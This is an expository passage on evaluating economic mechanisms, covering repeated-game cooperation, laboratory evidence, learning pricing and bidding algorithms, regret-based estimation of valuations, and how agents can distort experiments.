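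| | Other seller's price is high | Other seller's price is low |
|---|---|---|
| **Own price is high** | 10 | 0 |
| **Own price is low** | 15 | 5 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which a high price corresponds to staying silent. Economists call the four payoffs T for temptation (15), R for reward (10), P for punishment (5) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). If the sellers meet only once, both charge the low price and earn 5. The new rule costs each of them €2.

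Now suppose that the same two sellers compete again the next day with probability δ, and so on. Each might follow a strategy called grim trigger, which keeps the price high until anyone charges a low price and then charges a low price forever. Sticking to it earns R every day, or R/(1 − δ) in total on average. Undercutting earns T today and P on every later day, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Sticking to the high price is at least as good if

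R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Here the threshold is 5/10 = 0.5. With δ = 0.9, keeping the high price earns 100 in total and undercutting earns 60. With δ = 0.3, the totals are 14.29 and 17.14, so a seller would undercut even if it trusted the other.

Above the threshold, the new rule can therefore leave each seller €3 a day better off instead of €2 worse off. But always charging the low price remains an equilibrium for any δ, so the selection problem returns. By the folk theorem, if agents are patient enough, repeated play can support any feasible payoffs that give each agent at least as much as they could guarantee themselves on their own.

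A trial that matched sellers with a new rival every day would correctly estimate a loss of €2 for strangers, but it would not show what sellers do when they face the same rival every day. A trial that kept the same rivals together but announced the last day could also mislead. Neither seller has a reason to keep the price high on the last day, so the threat of low prices that day cannot deter undercutting the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day.

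### Cooperation in the laboratory

We need data to learn which of the possible equilibria people reach. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) pools data from 15 experimental papers on the prisoner's dilemma, covering 157,170 choices by 2,415 participants. In the repeated games, two participants played together, and a random draw after each round determined whether they continued. Participants then played further games, so the experimenters could see how experience changed their choices.

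The effect of repetition grew with experience. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the chance of another round from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases first-round cooperation from 49% to 62% in a participant's first game, but from 20% to 81% in the fifteenth. A short trial would therefore miss most of this effect.

In the seventh game, 49% of participants started by cooperating when grim trigger could sustain cooperation, and 14% did when it could not. However, passing the threshold did not guarantee a high rate. In three experiments with a continuation probability of 0.875, all above their thresholds, the rates were 86%, 35% and 30%.

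Much of this variation depends on how confident a player must be in her partner. Suppose a seller in the marketplace thinks the other seller will follow either grim trigger or a permanent low price. She should start with a high price only if she puts the chance of grim trigger at two thirds or more when δ = 0.6, or at one ninth or more when δ = 0.9. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high cooperation only where the required confidence was small. This gives an analyst some basis for predicting which equilibrium people will choose, though the relationship is loose.

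Chance events also made groups behave differently, so two trials of the same rules could drift towards different outcomes. Participants were 12 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating if their partner in the previous game had done so, and about 6 points more likely after a 15-round game than after a five-round one.

The survey also covers an experiment by John Duffy and Jack Ochs that compared fixed pairs with random re-matching after every round. Its payoffs were equivalent to those in the marketplace example, with δ = 0.9. Cooperation rose slightly with experience in fixed pairs, but fell to about the level expected in a game played once in anonymous groups of six and 14. In theory, these groups could have kept cooperating, because anyone who met a defector could start defecting, and the defection would eventually spread back to the person who started it. In other experiments,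 people cooperated more with new partners when they could see how those partners had behaved, so a marketplace that publishes sellers' past conduct may make strangers behave more like fixed partners.

Experiments by one or both of the survey's authors supplied 67% of the choices, but the main results also hold in the other researchers' data.

### Pricing agents that keep the same partner

Sellers increasingly let software set their prices. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, tested in a randomised experiment whether such programs charge more when they keep meeting the same rival. Each simulated agent set its price with a form of Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that Demiroglu's firms used. Each agent also had a small language model attached, which had almost no influence on the price.

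Each run had four agents, which competed in pairs in 16 markets for 8,000 rounds. In half of the runs, each agent kept the same rival. In the other half, the researchers re-paired the agents at random about every 50 rounds. They also varied whether agents could see their rival's past prices and whether agents could send messages. They ran each of the eight combinations five times, for 40 runs in total. Profit is scaled so that 0 is the competitive level and 1 is what a single owner of both sellers would earn.

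The researchers registered their main hypotheses and analysis before the runs. They chose other comparisons after seeing the data and ran further experiments that they label exploratory.

| Effect of keeping the same partner | Status | Estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Profit, averaged over training | Registered, primary | +0.27 (0.20 to 0.35) |
| Profit at the end, rival's prices hidden | Chosen afterwards | +0.52 (0.42 to 0.62) |
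| Profit at the end, rival's prices visible | Chosen afterwards | +0.15 (−0.13 to 0.46) |
| Profit, simpler learner with one permanent partner | Exploratory | +0.23 (0.13 to 0.33) |
| Profit, simpler learner with about three permanent partners | Exploratory | +0.05 (−0.07 to 0.17) |

The primary effect was positive in all 20 pairs of runs. With visible prices, though, much of the effect seems to reflect how quickly profits rose, because the gap at the end of training was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

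Grim trigger cannot explain the result with hidden prices, because an agent could not see a price cut and so could not punish it. Most of these agents also had not reached an equilibrium. From 80% of the starting points tested, an agent with a permanent partner could have gained immediately by cutting its price. Where prices were visible, a registered test of whether permanent partners learned to punish more was inconclusive, and it had only about a 50% chance of detecting the smallest effect of interest.

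Arslan and colleagues think that two agents that keep meeting may learn from the same run of prices and come to overestimate high prices together. About half of the predictions they derived from this idea were in the right direction, so it remains a candidate explanation. Re-pairing made no detectable difference in a version with only two agents, where each agent always got the same partner back. This suggests that the number of rivals an agent meets matters, rather than the interruption itself.

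In another exploratory extension, the researchers asked untrained language models to set prices. When the instructions left out the rival's price, two models from the Qwen family earned more with a permanent partner in every planned comparison. When the instructions included it, the results were mixed, and models from two other families showed no effect. All of these experiments used one simulated market with two sellers at a time, so they can't tell us the size of any effect on real marketplaces.

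## Modelling how agents learn

An analyst who doubts that agents are in equilibrium can model how they adapt, as in the learning forecasts of the British electricity market. With a good enough model, she could make a long-run forecast from a short test and recover valuations from bids that have not settled. She could also predict where the bids will settle, which need not be the equilibrium of the textbook auction.

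### Levels of reasoning

Toulis and Parkes start from the idea that agents' actions change between mechanisms, but agents carry over their way of choosing actions, which the paper calls a behaviour. A behaviour is not directly observable, but the analyst can infer it from actions. Assumption 1 is that every agent, at every time and under every assignment, has one behaviour from a fixed, finite list.

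A behavioural model then gives the probability of each action for each behaviour:

P(Aᵢ(t; Z) = a | Bᵢ(t; Z) = b, Gⱼ)

Here Aᵢ is agent i's action, Bᵢ is her behaviour and Gⱼ stands for the rules she is under. Toulis and Parkes use a model that Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson published in 1994, with three levels of sophistication:

- A level-0 agent picks an action at random.
- A level-1 agent assumes that everyone else is level 0.
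- A level-2 agent assumes that everyone else is level 1.

Agents at levels 1 and 2 work out the expected payoff uₐ of each action a and choose that action with probability proportional to exp(λuₐ). The precision λ measures how strongly payoffs guide the choice. When λ = 0 the agent chooses at random, and when λ is large she almost always picks the action with the highest payoff. The model has three precisions, one for level-1 agents, one that level-2 agents attribute to their level-1 opponents, and one for level-2 agents.

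The two firms choosing between plug designs H and L each get €4 million if both choose H, €1 million if both choose L, and nothing otherwise. A level-1 firm expects €2 million from H and €0.5 million from L. With a precision of 1 and payoffs in millions of euros, it chooses H with probability e²/(e² + e⁰·⁵), or 82%. A level-2 firm facing a level-1 rival expects €3.27 million from H and €0.18 million from L, and chooses H 96% of the time. Suppose the government then raises the payoff for both choosing L to €3 million.

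| Level | Share of firms | Chooses H, old payoffs | Chooses H, new payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 82% | 62% |
| 2 | 30% | 96% | 80% |
| All firms | 100% | 80% | 65% |

The analyst can estimate the levels and precisions from choices under the old payoffs, then use these estimates to forecast choices under the new payoffs. Equilibrium theory gives no single forecast here because, before and after the change, it is an equilibrium for both agents to choose H and also for both to choose L.

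### How the mix of levels changes

Firms may become more sophisticated with experience, so the method also needs a temporal model. Let βⱼ(t; Z) be the shares of the levels at time t among agents under rules j. The temporal model draws the starting shares from a distribution with parameters φⱼ, and draws later shares from a distribution that depends on the earlier ones and on parameters ψⱼ.

In their application, Toulis and Parkes convert the shares into two numbers, the logarithm of the ratio of level 1 to level 0 and that of level 2 to level 0. Each of these numbers, w, follows the equation

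wₜ = ψ₁ + ψ₂wₜ₋₁ + ψ₃εₜ

where εₜ is random noise. If ψ₁ = 0.2, ψ₂ = 0.8 and there is no noise, both numbers move towards 0.2/(1 − 0.8) = 1. The mix in the table would then drift from 20%, 50% and 30% to about 16%, 42% and 42%, and the forecast share of firms choosing H under the new payoffs would rise from 65% to 68%. The mix settles only if ψ₂ lies between −1 and 1. This equation also makes levels 1 and 2 equally common in the long run, a restriction that comes from its form and not from evidence.

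Two further assumptions connect a test on part of the population to a world in which everyone is under the same rules. Assumption 2 concerns the start of the test:

ρβ₁(0; Z) + (1 − ρ)β₀(0; Z) = β⁽⁰⁾

Here ρ is the share of agents under the new rules, and β⁽⁰⁾ is the population's starting mix of behaviours, which does not depend on who got which rules. Agents arrive with their behaviours already formed, and the assignment only divides them between the groups. If half the agents start with shares of 10%, 50% and 40% across three behaviours, and the other half with 30%, 50% and 20%, the whole population starts with 20%, 50% and 30%, as it would under any other assignment. The assumption fails if agents learn which rules they will face and prepare for the test, for example by hiring an adviser.

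Assumption 3 is a version of ignorability for behaviour:

Z ⊥ βⱼ(t; Z) | Fₜ₋₁, Gⱼ

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and Fₜ₋₁ is the history of behaviour up to the previous period. Given that history and the rules a group is under, the group's next mix of levels does not depend on the assignment. In Toulis and Parkes's example of a violation, an agent behaves differently because the experimenter has grouped her with friends or with foes. They suggest checking the assumption by running several experiments under the same rules with different assignments and seeing whether the estimated parameters change.

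The behavioural model calculates an agent's payoffs from the rules of her own group, which suits a test where each group plays separately. For the Cournot market, the analyst would have to add the effect of rivals' subsidies to the model.

### From a short test to a long-run forecast

The algorithm of Toulis and Parkes simulates many possible histories and gives most weight to those that fit the test data:

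1. Draw values for the parameters from prior distributions, which express what the analyst believes before seeing the data, and draw a starting mix of levels for each group.
2. Average the two starting mixes, weighted by group size, to get β⁽⁰⁾.
3. Imagine one population entirely under the new rules and another entirely under the old, both starting from β⁽⁰⁾.
4. Use the temporal model to simulate the mix of levels in each population up to the horizon T.
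5. Use the behavioural model to draw actions at T, and calculate the revenue.
6. Calculate how probable the simulated history makes the actions that the corresponding group took in the test.
7. Repeat many times, average the revenues for each set of rules with these probabilities as weights, and subtract one average from the other.

Suppose three simulated histories under the new rules end with revenues of €10, €20 and €30, and the test data have probabilities of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.06 under them. The forecast is the average revenue weighted by these probabilities, (0.1 + 0.6 + 1.8)/0.1 = €25. This is closer than the unweighted average of €20 to the €30 in the history that fits best.

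Under Theorem 1, if the three assumptions hold and both models are known, the output converges as the number of simulated histories grows, and on average equals the long-run effect CE(T). Running more simulations removes only simulation error, and does not make up for a short test or a small number of agents. The average is also taken over the prior distributions, so the forecast can be systematically too high or too low in a market whose true parameters are far from what the analyst expected. Toulis and Parkes left a full analysis of the estimate's variance to later work. They acknowledge that researchers have not settled how accurately such behavioural models predict actions, but argue that a model can be useful without being completely accurate.

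### A test on forty players

To try out the method, Toulis and Parkes reused a laboratory experiment that Rapoport and Boebel published in 1992. In each round, two players each chose one of five actions, and the pair of choices determined whether the first player won or lost. Twenty people played with payoffs of $10 for a win and −$6 for a loss, and another twenty with $15 and −$1. Each person played four periods of 60 rounds.

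Toulis and Parkes imagined a designer who charges a fee for each action and wants to know how the higher payoffs would change fee income. They used the first three periods as the test, treated the fourth as the long run, and repeated this for 25 randomly chosen sets of fees. The naive method uses the difference between the groups in the third period as the forecast. Difference-in-differences subtracts the first-period difference from the third-period difference.

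| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Behavioural and temporal models | 0.045 |
| Naive difference | 0.185 |
| Difference-in-differences | 0.361 |

The raw data show why the simple methods do badly. Suppose the only fee is $1 whenever the first player chooses action 1.

| Period | Chose action 1, old payoffs | Chose action 1, new payoffs | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.8% | 25.8% | −5.0 |
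| 2 | 29.3% | 29.0% | −0.3 |
| 3 | 27.3% | 35.5% | +8.2 |
| 4 | 29.5% | 32.3% | +2.8 |

The naive forecast is a gain of 8.2 cents per round, and difference-in-differences gives 8.2 + 5.0 = 13.2 cents. The gain in the fourth period was 2.8 cents.

Toulis and Parkes call their use of the data slightly artificial, and the exercise is a weaker test of the method than it might seem from the errors. The new payoffs are the old ones plus $5 for every outcome. In the behavioural model, only the differences between the payoffs of actions matter, and these are the same in both games. A given mix of levels therefore produces the same actions in both, and the method can forecast a difference between the two groups only if their mixes change differently over time. So the test does not show whether the model can predict how people respond to a real change in incentives. The method may have beaten the others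 partly because it smooths out chance movements like the jump in period 3.

Equilibrium theory also predicts no effect. In equilibrium, each player chooses action 1 three eighths of the time, action 2 a quarter of the time and each of the others one eighth of the time, whatever the payoffs, as long as winning is better than losing. Toulis and Parkes do not report this prediction's error. With independent fees between $0 and $1, the published frequencies imply that its average squared error is about 0.001, compared with 0.0007 for the naive method and 0.004 for difference-in-differences. The errors in the first table are far larger and must be on another scale, so their ranking is more informative than their values.

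No one observed all forty players under the same payoffs. The "truth" used to check the forecast is the difference between the same two groups in the fourth period. Because people played only against others in their own group, this comparison tests the forecast over time, but not the step from a split population to one in which everyone faces the same payoffs.

In their earlier work on kidney exchanges, Toulis and Parkes simulated the hospitals, so they knew the true effect of a new mechanism. It raised the share of hospitals that reported all their patients by 10 percentage points in round 5 and by 44 points in round 100. Using data from round 5, a method that ignored incentives estimated the long-run effect at 12 points, and one that assumed hospitals tend to choose what benefits them estimated about 27. When the reports gave almost no information about which hospitals were honest, the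 second estimate rose to about 33. It was then closer to the true long-run effect only because it relied almost entirely on the assumed incentives, which were correct in the simulation.

### Valuations from regret

The models above specify how agents reason and how their reasoning changes. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assume only that a bidder learns well enough to end up with low regret, meaning that no single bid, used in every auction, would have earned her much more than the bids she made. Many simple learning algorithms achieve this, and so does a bidder who always plays her equilibrium strategy.

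Suppose the analyst knows everyone's bids and the rules. For any alternative bid b′, she can calculate ΔP(b′), the change in how often the bidder would have won by always bidding b′, and ΔC(b′), the change in her average payment. A bidder with valuation v has a regret of at most ε if, for every b′,

v × ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε

The left side is the value of the extra wins, and the right side is their cost plus the allowance for mistakes. Alternative bids that would have won more often put upper limits on v, and those that would have won less often put lower limits on it.

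Suppose Anna is still learning how to bid in first-price auctions. She enters ten, each for a similar painting that she values at €80. Bids must be multiples of €10, and she bids €30 in five auctions and €40 in the other five. The table compares her results with what each possible bid would have achieved against the same rivals if she had used it in all ten auctions.

| Bids | Auctions won | Total paid |
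|---|---|---|
| Always €20 | 3 | €60 |
| Always €30 | 6 | €180 |
| Always €40 | 9 | €360 |
| Always €50 | 10 | €500 |
| Anna's actual bids | 8 | €290 |

Always bidding €40 would have won her one more painting for €70 more, so if she has no regret, her valuation is at most €70. Always bidding €30 would have won two fewer paintings and saved €110, so her valuation must also be at least €55. The other two bids give looser limits. The resulting range, €55 to €70, excludes her true valuation of €80. If the analyst allows a regret of €1 per auction, the range widens to €50 to €80, and at €2 it widens to €45 to €90.

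An analyst who assumed that each of Anna's bids was a best response to the same rivals would conclude that Anna's valuation is exactly €60, because bids of €30 and €40 are equally good only at that valuation. The regret method avoids this false precision, but the analyst has to decide how much regret to allow and cannot determine that from the bids alone.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to nine advertisers on Microsoft's search engine Bing who changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour. Search engines sold the positions next to their results through generalised second-price auctions, in which each advertiser paid the lowest bid that would have kept its position. For each advertisement, Nekipelov and colleagues chose the valuation with the lowest regret relative to the possible gain. Bids averaged about 60% of these valuations. Regret was almost zero for about 30%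 of the advertisements, and for the rest it was spread between zero and 40% of the possible gain. They suggest that the bidders were still learning in many of the cases with higher regret. They could not check the valuations, because only the advertisers knew them.

### Players with assigned valuations

A laboratory experiment removes this difficulty, because the experimenter chooses the valuations. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (Nisan and Noti, 2018) uses one with 120 participants in groups of five. Each group took part in an advertising auction every second for 25 minutes, and participants could change their bids at any time. The five valuations in each group ranged from 21 to 45 coins per click.

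Half of the groups used the generalised second-price rule, and half used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, under which bidding one's valuation is always best. The regret method estimated each player's valuation as the one that gave the lowest regret over the second half of the session. The table compares the method's typical error, as a percentage of the true valuation, with the errors of methods that assume equilibrium.

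| Auction | Method | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | Lowest regret | 23.4% |
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | Average bid | 23.4% |
| Generalised second-price | Lowest regret | 25.5% |
| Generalised second-price | Best response to rivals' bids | 28.9% |
| Generalised second-price | One particular equilibrium | 30.6% |

The regret method did at least as well as the alternatives, though only its advantage over the last of them was statistically significant. The players had not reached an equilibrium, and the method did not require them to. They changed their bids more and more often as the session went on, even where truthful bidding was best.

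All the methods estimated low valuations poorly. Players with the highest valuation lost less than 6% of what their best constant bid would have earned, but those with the lowest lost more than half. Nisan and Noti think that players who should have come last kept trying to win. Valuations were assigned at random, so the players' backgrounds cannot explain this. Their overbidding led the regret method to overestimate their valuations, by an average of 37% for the lowest valuations in the generalised second-price auctions. High regret can therefore reflect a low valuation as well as unfinished learning. This matters for setting a reserve price, which affects revenue mostly through bidders with low valuations.

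Averaging the regret estimate with the average bid cut the error in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auctions to 21.7%. Nisan and Noti also got better results by averaging all possible valuations, with more weight on those that implied less regret.

Accurate valuations alone are not enough for a forecast, because the analyst must also predict how the same agents would bid under other rules. *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* (2020) therefore estimates the parameters of bidders' learning rules together with their valuations. *Advancing Ad Auction Realism* (2023) also bases its estimates on a learning model instead of an equilibrium, and its method does not depend on the auction format. To forecast the effect of a rule change with such a model, the analyst simulates the estimated learners under the new rules and observes their eventual bids.

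### What low regret leaves open

If every agent has low regret, the record of their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of play in which no agent would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews this result and the algorithms that lead to such equilibria. In this equilibrium, unlike in a Nash equilibrium, agents' actions may be correlated, which can greatly affect revenue.

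*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) gives an example for first-price auctions. Suppose Anna and Ben both value every painting at €100 and let software bid for them. In each auction, the two programs submit the same bid, which is €0, €46, €64 or €73 equally often, and a coin toss decides who wins. Each bidder gains €27.13 on average. The table shows what Anna would gain by switching to a fixed bid just above one of these four.

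| Anna's fixed bid | Share of auctions she wins | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| €1 | 25% | €24.75 |
| €47 | 50% | €26.50 |
| €65 | 75% | €26.25 |
| €74 | 100% | €26.00 |

No fixed bid does better, so neither bidder has regret, and the seller collects €45.75 on average. If both programs bid €99, neither bidder has regret either, but the seller collects €99. An analyst who knows the valuations exactly and assumes only low regret cannot tell which of these outcomes occurred. *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (2026) reports that when valuations vary, low regret can still allow outcomes far from the competitive equilibrium for some distributions, however finely bidders can adjust their bids.

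A stricter standard, low swap regret, rules out the first outcome. An agent has low swap regret if she could not have gained much by replacing one of her actions with another every time she used it. Anna's program fails this test because she gains €50 on average when it bids €0, but would gain €99 if it bid €1 instead. In first-price auctions with fixed valuations, bidders with no swap regret end up with the same winner and price as truthful bidders in a second-price auction. *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions* (2026) proves the first polynomial bounds on how quickly revenue approaches the second-price level. Algorithms that guarantee low swap regret are often complicated, though, so real bidding software may not have it.

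### When software bids in both formats

Kolumbus and Nisan also simulated particular algorithms, mostly multiplicative weights. This algorithm keeps a weight for every possible bid. After each auction, it raises the weights of the bids that would have earned more, then picks its next bid at random in proportion to the weights. Hartline bounds the regret of an algorithm of this kind. With 100 possible bids and payoffs between €0 and €100, average regret is at most about €4.30 per auction after 10,000 auctions and about €0.43 after a million.

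Suppose a painting is worth €100 to Anna and €50 to Ben in every auction, and each has given their valuation to a program of this kind. In equilibrium, Anna wins and pays about €50 in either format.

| Format | Revenue in equilibrium | Revenue with learning programs |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price | €50 | About €27 |
| First-price | €50 | About €50 |

Under second-price rules, Anna's program soon learns to bid above €50, because those bids always win. Ben's program then earns zero whatever it bids, so it doesn't learn to bid closer to €50. It keeps bidding at random below his valuation, and Anna pays whatever it bids. Under first-price rules, Anna's program would earn more by winning with bids below €50, but Ben's program starts winning whenever it bids that low, which keeps her bid near his valuation. Switching from second-price to first-price rules would therefore raise revenue by about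 €23, although the equilibrium forecast is no change.

Kolumbus and Nisan expect the loss under second-price rules to be smaller in real advertising auctions, where many bidders take part and their valuations vary. The result also depends on how the programs begin. According to earlier research they cite, similar programs do learn to bid their valuations if they first bid at random for a long time, because a program like Ben's then takes part in enough auctions that a higher bid would have won.

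The second-price auction also stops being strategy-proof for the people who use the programs. Suppose a painting is worth €40 to Clara, and she competes with Ben. If she enters her true value into her program, she always loses. If she enters €100, she always wins, pays about €27 on average and gains about €13. Under first-price rules, entering the true value is best in the long run. An analyst could therefore go wrong by treating the valuations that users enter as policy-invariant, because users have reason to enter different numbers under different auction formats.

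The first-price result in the table came from simulations, and Kolumbus and Nisan proved it only for cases in which play converges. In *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions*, Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin (2026) have since proved a similar result without that condition for online gradient ascent, in which a program repeatedly shifts its bidding probabilities in the direction that would have raised its payoff. If bids and valuations are whole euros, average revenue in the long run is at least the second-highest valuation minus €2. Only the two bidders with the highest valuations have to use the algorithm, as long as nobody bids more than their own valuation. The proof covers auctions with fixed valuations and concerns long-run averages, so a designer cannot use it to estimate her revenue in the first weeks.

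### Which algorithm, and which goal

Other algorithms can settle on different outcomes. Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz found in 2022 that two bidders using Q-learning in first-price auctions settled on bids well below equilibrium. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, reproduced this result when each program started with very high scores for every bid and gave future payoffs a lot of weight. Bids rose towards equilibrium when the scores started at zero, when the programs gave less weight to the future, or when a Q-learning program faced a different kind of algorithm. Bichler and colleagues conclude that such collusion is an exception, but an analyst without access to the bidders' software would not know which case applied to her market.

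They also simulated bidders who drew new valuations for every auction, which is closer to the original example of Anna and Ben. Programs that learned only from their own payoffs came close to equilibrium, and the two formats earned about the same, as Vickrey's theorem predicts. These simulations ran for 10 million auctions, more than an auction house will ever hold, though a large advertising exchange reaches that number quickly.

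The two formats earned different amounts when the bidders wanted something other than profit. Companies that bid on behalf of advertisers often aim for a high return on investment, (v − p)/p, where v is the valuation and p the price. A painting worth €80 returns 100% if it costs €40 and 300% if it costs €20, so such a bidder prefers a few cheap wins to many expensive ones. Under second-price rules, her best bid is still her valuation. Under first-price rules, with one rival of the same kind, valuations between €0 and €100 and a reserve price of €5, Bichler and colleagues show that her equilibrium bid is

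v/(1 + ln(v/5))

For a valuation of €80, this is about €21, compared with €40 for a bidder who maximises profit. The seller's average revenue would be about €18 under first-price rules and €34 under second-price rules, so the switch would cost her almost half her revenue even after everyone had finished learning.

This loss shrinks as more bidders compete. The advertising platform that Alcobendas and Zeithammer studied showed no sign of a lasting loss that large. The bidders there may have cared about profit, or there may have been enough of them to make the loss too small to notice. An analyst who had simulated the switch in advance with two bidders of this kind would have forecast a large permanent loss.

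## Agents who try to influence the evaluation

A test measures the effect of a mechanism only if no agent acts to influence its conclusion. Anna had a reason to do so when the auction house tested a reserve price, because staying away from the test lots could have persuaded the house to drop the reserve price. Agents can also distort a test by putting little effort into the treatment or by changing the characteristics that a decision rule uses, and each of these problems needs its own remedy.

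### Refusing to buy

Suppose a buyer values a good at €0.70 in every round. The seller knows that she will pay €0.40 and tests a price of €0.60 for one round. For the next ten rounds, he will charge €0.60 if she buys in the test and €0.40 if she refuses.

| Choice in the test | Gain in the test | Gain in the next ten rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | €0.10 | 10 × €0.10 = €1.00 | €1.10 |
| Refuse | €0 | 10 × €0.30 = €3.00 | €3.00 |

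She refuses, and the seller wrongly concludes that she values the good at less than €0.60.

This incentive shrinks when the seller sets one price for many buyers, because a single refusal then rarely decides the test. Refusing costs the buyer €0.10 now and gains her €2 later if it changes the seller's decision, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of changing the decision is above 5%. Suppose everyone would pay €0.40. The seller then keeps the higher price only if more than two thirds of buyers accept it. Even if each of the others is two thirds likely to accept, which makes the result very close, her refusal has about an 8% chance of deciding the test among 100 other buyers. Among 1,000, the chance is less than 3%, so she does better by buying.

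Even in a large market, buyers have a reason to influence future prices if the seller sets a separate price for each buyer based on that buyer's past behavior. *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions* (2020) contrasts markets where each buyer is too small to affect future prices with markets where each buyer's actions can change them. Online advertising often works the second way, because sellers learn a personal reserve price for each advertiser. As *Dynamic Incentive-aware Learning* (2020) explains, advertisers may therefore bid below their valuations, even in second-price auctions, to get lower reserve prices later.

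A seller can remove this incentive by setting each buyer's price from what other buyers did. This works if buyers are similar enough for the comparison to be useful and don't coordinate their refusals. Even then, the test measures only the short-run effect if buyers have not finished adapting.

### Contests between treatment providers

In some experiments, the agents provide the treatments. *Incentive-Compatible Experimental Design* (Toulis, Parkes and colleagues, 2018) considers a company that lets two marketing agencies advertise to different customers and promises the winner a one-year contract. Each agency can choose among several campaigns, and the company sees the sales but not which campaign each agency chose.

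Toulis and his co-authors define an agency's natural action as the campaign it would run if it had no competitor. The company wants to know which agency's natural action works better. An experiment is incentive-compatible if each agency has the best chance of winning when it takes its natural action, whatever the other agency does.

If a company tests two agencies and hires the one with the higher average profit, an agency can sometimes improve its chance of being hired by running a worse campaign. Suppose a weak agency can run a campaign that earns €2 per customer on average, with a variance of 20, or a riskier one that earns €1.50, with a variance of 100. Its rival's campaign earns €9, with a variance of 1. If profits are normally distributed and each agency gets one customer, the weak agency wins 6% of the time with the better campaign and 23% of the time with the riskier one. With ten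 customers each, it wins less than 1% of the time even with the riskier campaign. A larger test therefore makes the company less likely to hire the wrong agency, but the weak agency still has no reason to run its better campaign.

To align the incentives, the company needs an identifying statistic, which is a quantity it can calculate from the sales data that comes close, with enough customers, to how each agency would perform without competition. The company turns this statistic into a score. An agency's chance of winning depends on the expected gap between the two agencies' scores divided by the typical random error in that gap. The design is incentive-compatible if this ratio is highest when the agency takes its natural action.

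If the agencies' campaigns don't affect each other's customers, the company can use a score whose random error is the same size for every campaign, so agencies gain nothing by taking extra risk. For counts of purchases, the square root of the average is such a score. In a contest that Toulis and colleagues simulated with two groups of 50 customers, scoring by square roots also raised the better agency's chance of winning from 85% to 91%.

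Word of mouth makes the problem harder. Suppose the company assigns customer group 1 to agency 1 and customer group 2 to agency 2. Each campaign also reaches the rival's customers, but at half strength. The table shows how many purchases per customer each campaign would generate at full strength. The company cares about total purchases.

| Campaign | Group 1 | Group 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency 1, broad | 3 | 3 | 6 |
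| Agency 1, narrow | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Agency 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

If agency 1 runs the broad campaign, its own customers buy 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 items each and its rival's customers buy 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5, so it loses. If it runs the narrow campaign, its customers buy 5 items each and its rival's buy 3, so it wins. It therefore chooses the narrow campaign, which is worse for the company, because the broad one helps its rival.

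The company can solve this by assigning half of each group to each agency. When agency 1 runs the broad campaign, its customers buy 4 items each in group 1 and 4.5 in group 2, or 8.5 in total. Agency 2's total is 8. If T₁ and T₂ are the totals the company cares about, then T₁ + 0.5T₂ = 8.5 and T₂ + 0.5T₁ = 8, so T₁ = 6 and T₂ = 5. Agency 1 now wins with the broad campaign and would lose with the narrow one.

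The company has to know how strong word of mouth is. If it assumed a quarter of full strength instead of half, it would still choose agency 1, but it would estimate the totals at 6.9 and 6.3. The design measures what the winner can do without a competitor, which is its situation once it has the contract, but not whether customers will tire of the campaign during the year.

Providers can also look good by choosing whom to treat. Suppose a hospital can treat a fairly healthy patient, who would score 90 on a health scale with treatment and 85 without, and a sick one, who would score 60 with treatment and 20 without. If a regulator ranks hospitals by the average score of treated patients, the hospital does best by treating only the healthy one. Harris and Syrgkanis, in *Causal Inference under Incentives*, describe a 2023 proposal by Serena Wang and colleagues to reward the total treatment effect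 instead. That total is 5 if the hospital treats only the healthy patient and 45 if it treats both. The regulator can't observe how treated patients would have done without treatment, so it has to estimate this from similar untreated patients.

### Effort that the experimenter cannot see

People who receive a treatment may not use it properly. In a 2009 study, Pascaline Dupas and Jonathan Robinson opened savings accounts for people, 45% of whom never made a deposit. *Selective Trials* (Chassang, Padro i Miquel and Snowberg, 2010) shows why this makes a randomised trial hard to interpret.

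Their example is a product that makes water safe to drink. Suppose it raises a household's chance of staying healthy by 40 percentage points if the household uses it carefully, and does nothing otherwise. Only a quarter of households believe in it enough to make the effort, so an ordinary trial finds an average effect of 10 points. It would find the same if every household used the product carefully and careful use raised the chance of staying healthy by only 10 points.

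A selective trial also measures how much people want the treatment. Each household names the most it would pay, and the experimenter draws a price at random, which may be zero. Households that named at least that price buy the product at the drawn price, while the others pay nothing and form the control group. Naming the true maximum is best for the same reason that bidders should bid their true valuation in a second-price auction.

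Because the price is random, households with the same valuation end up in both groups, and the experimenter can compare them. Households that offer nothing don't use the product even if they get it free, so its effect on them is zero. Households that offer something intend to use it, and its effect on them is 40 points.

A trial's reported result can change how people behave afterward. Households may decide that the product is hardly worth the trouble if the reported benefit is 10 points, whereas a benefit of 40 points gives them a reason to use it.

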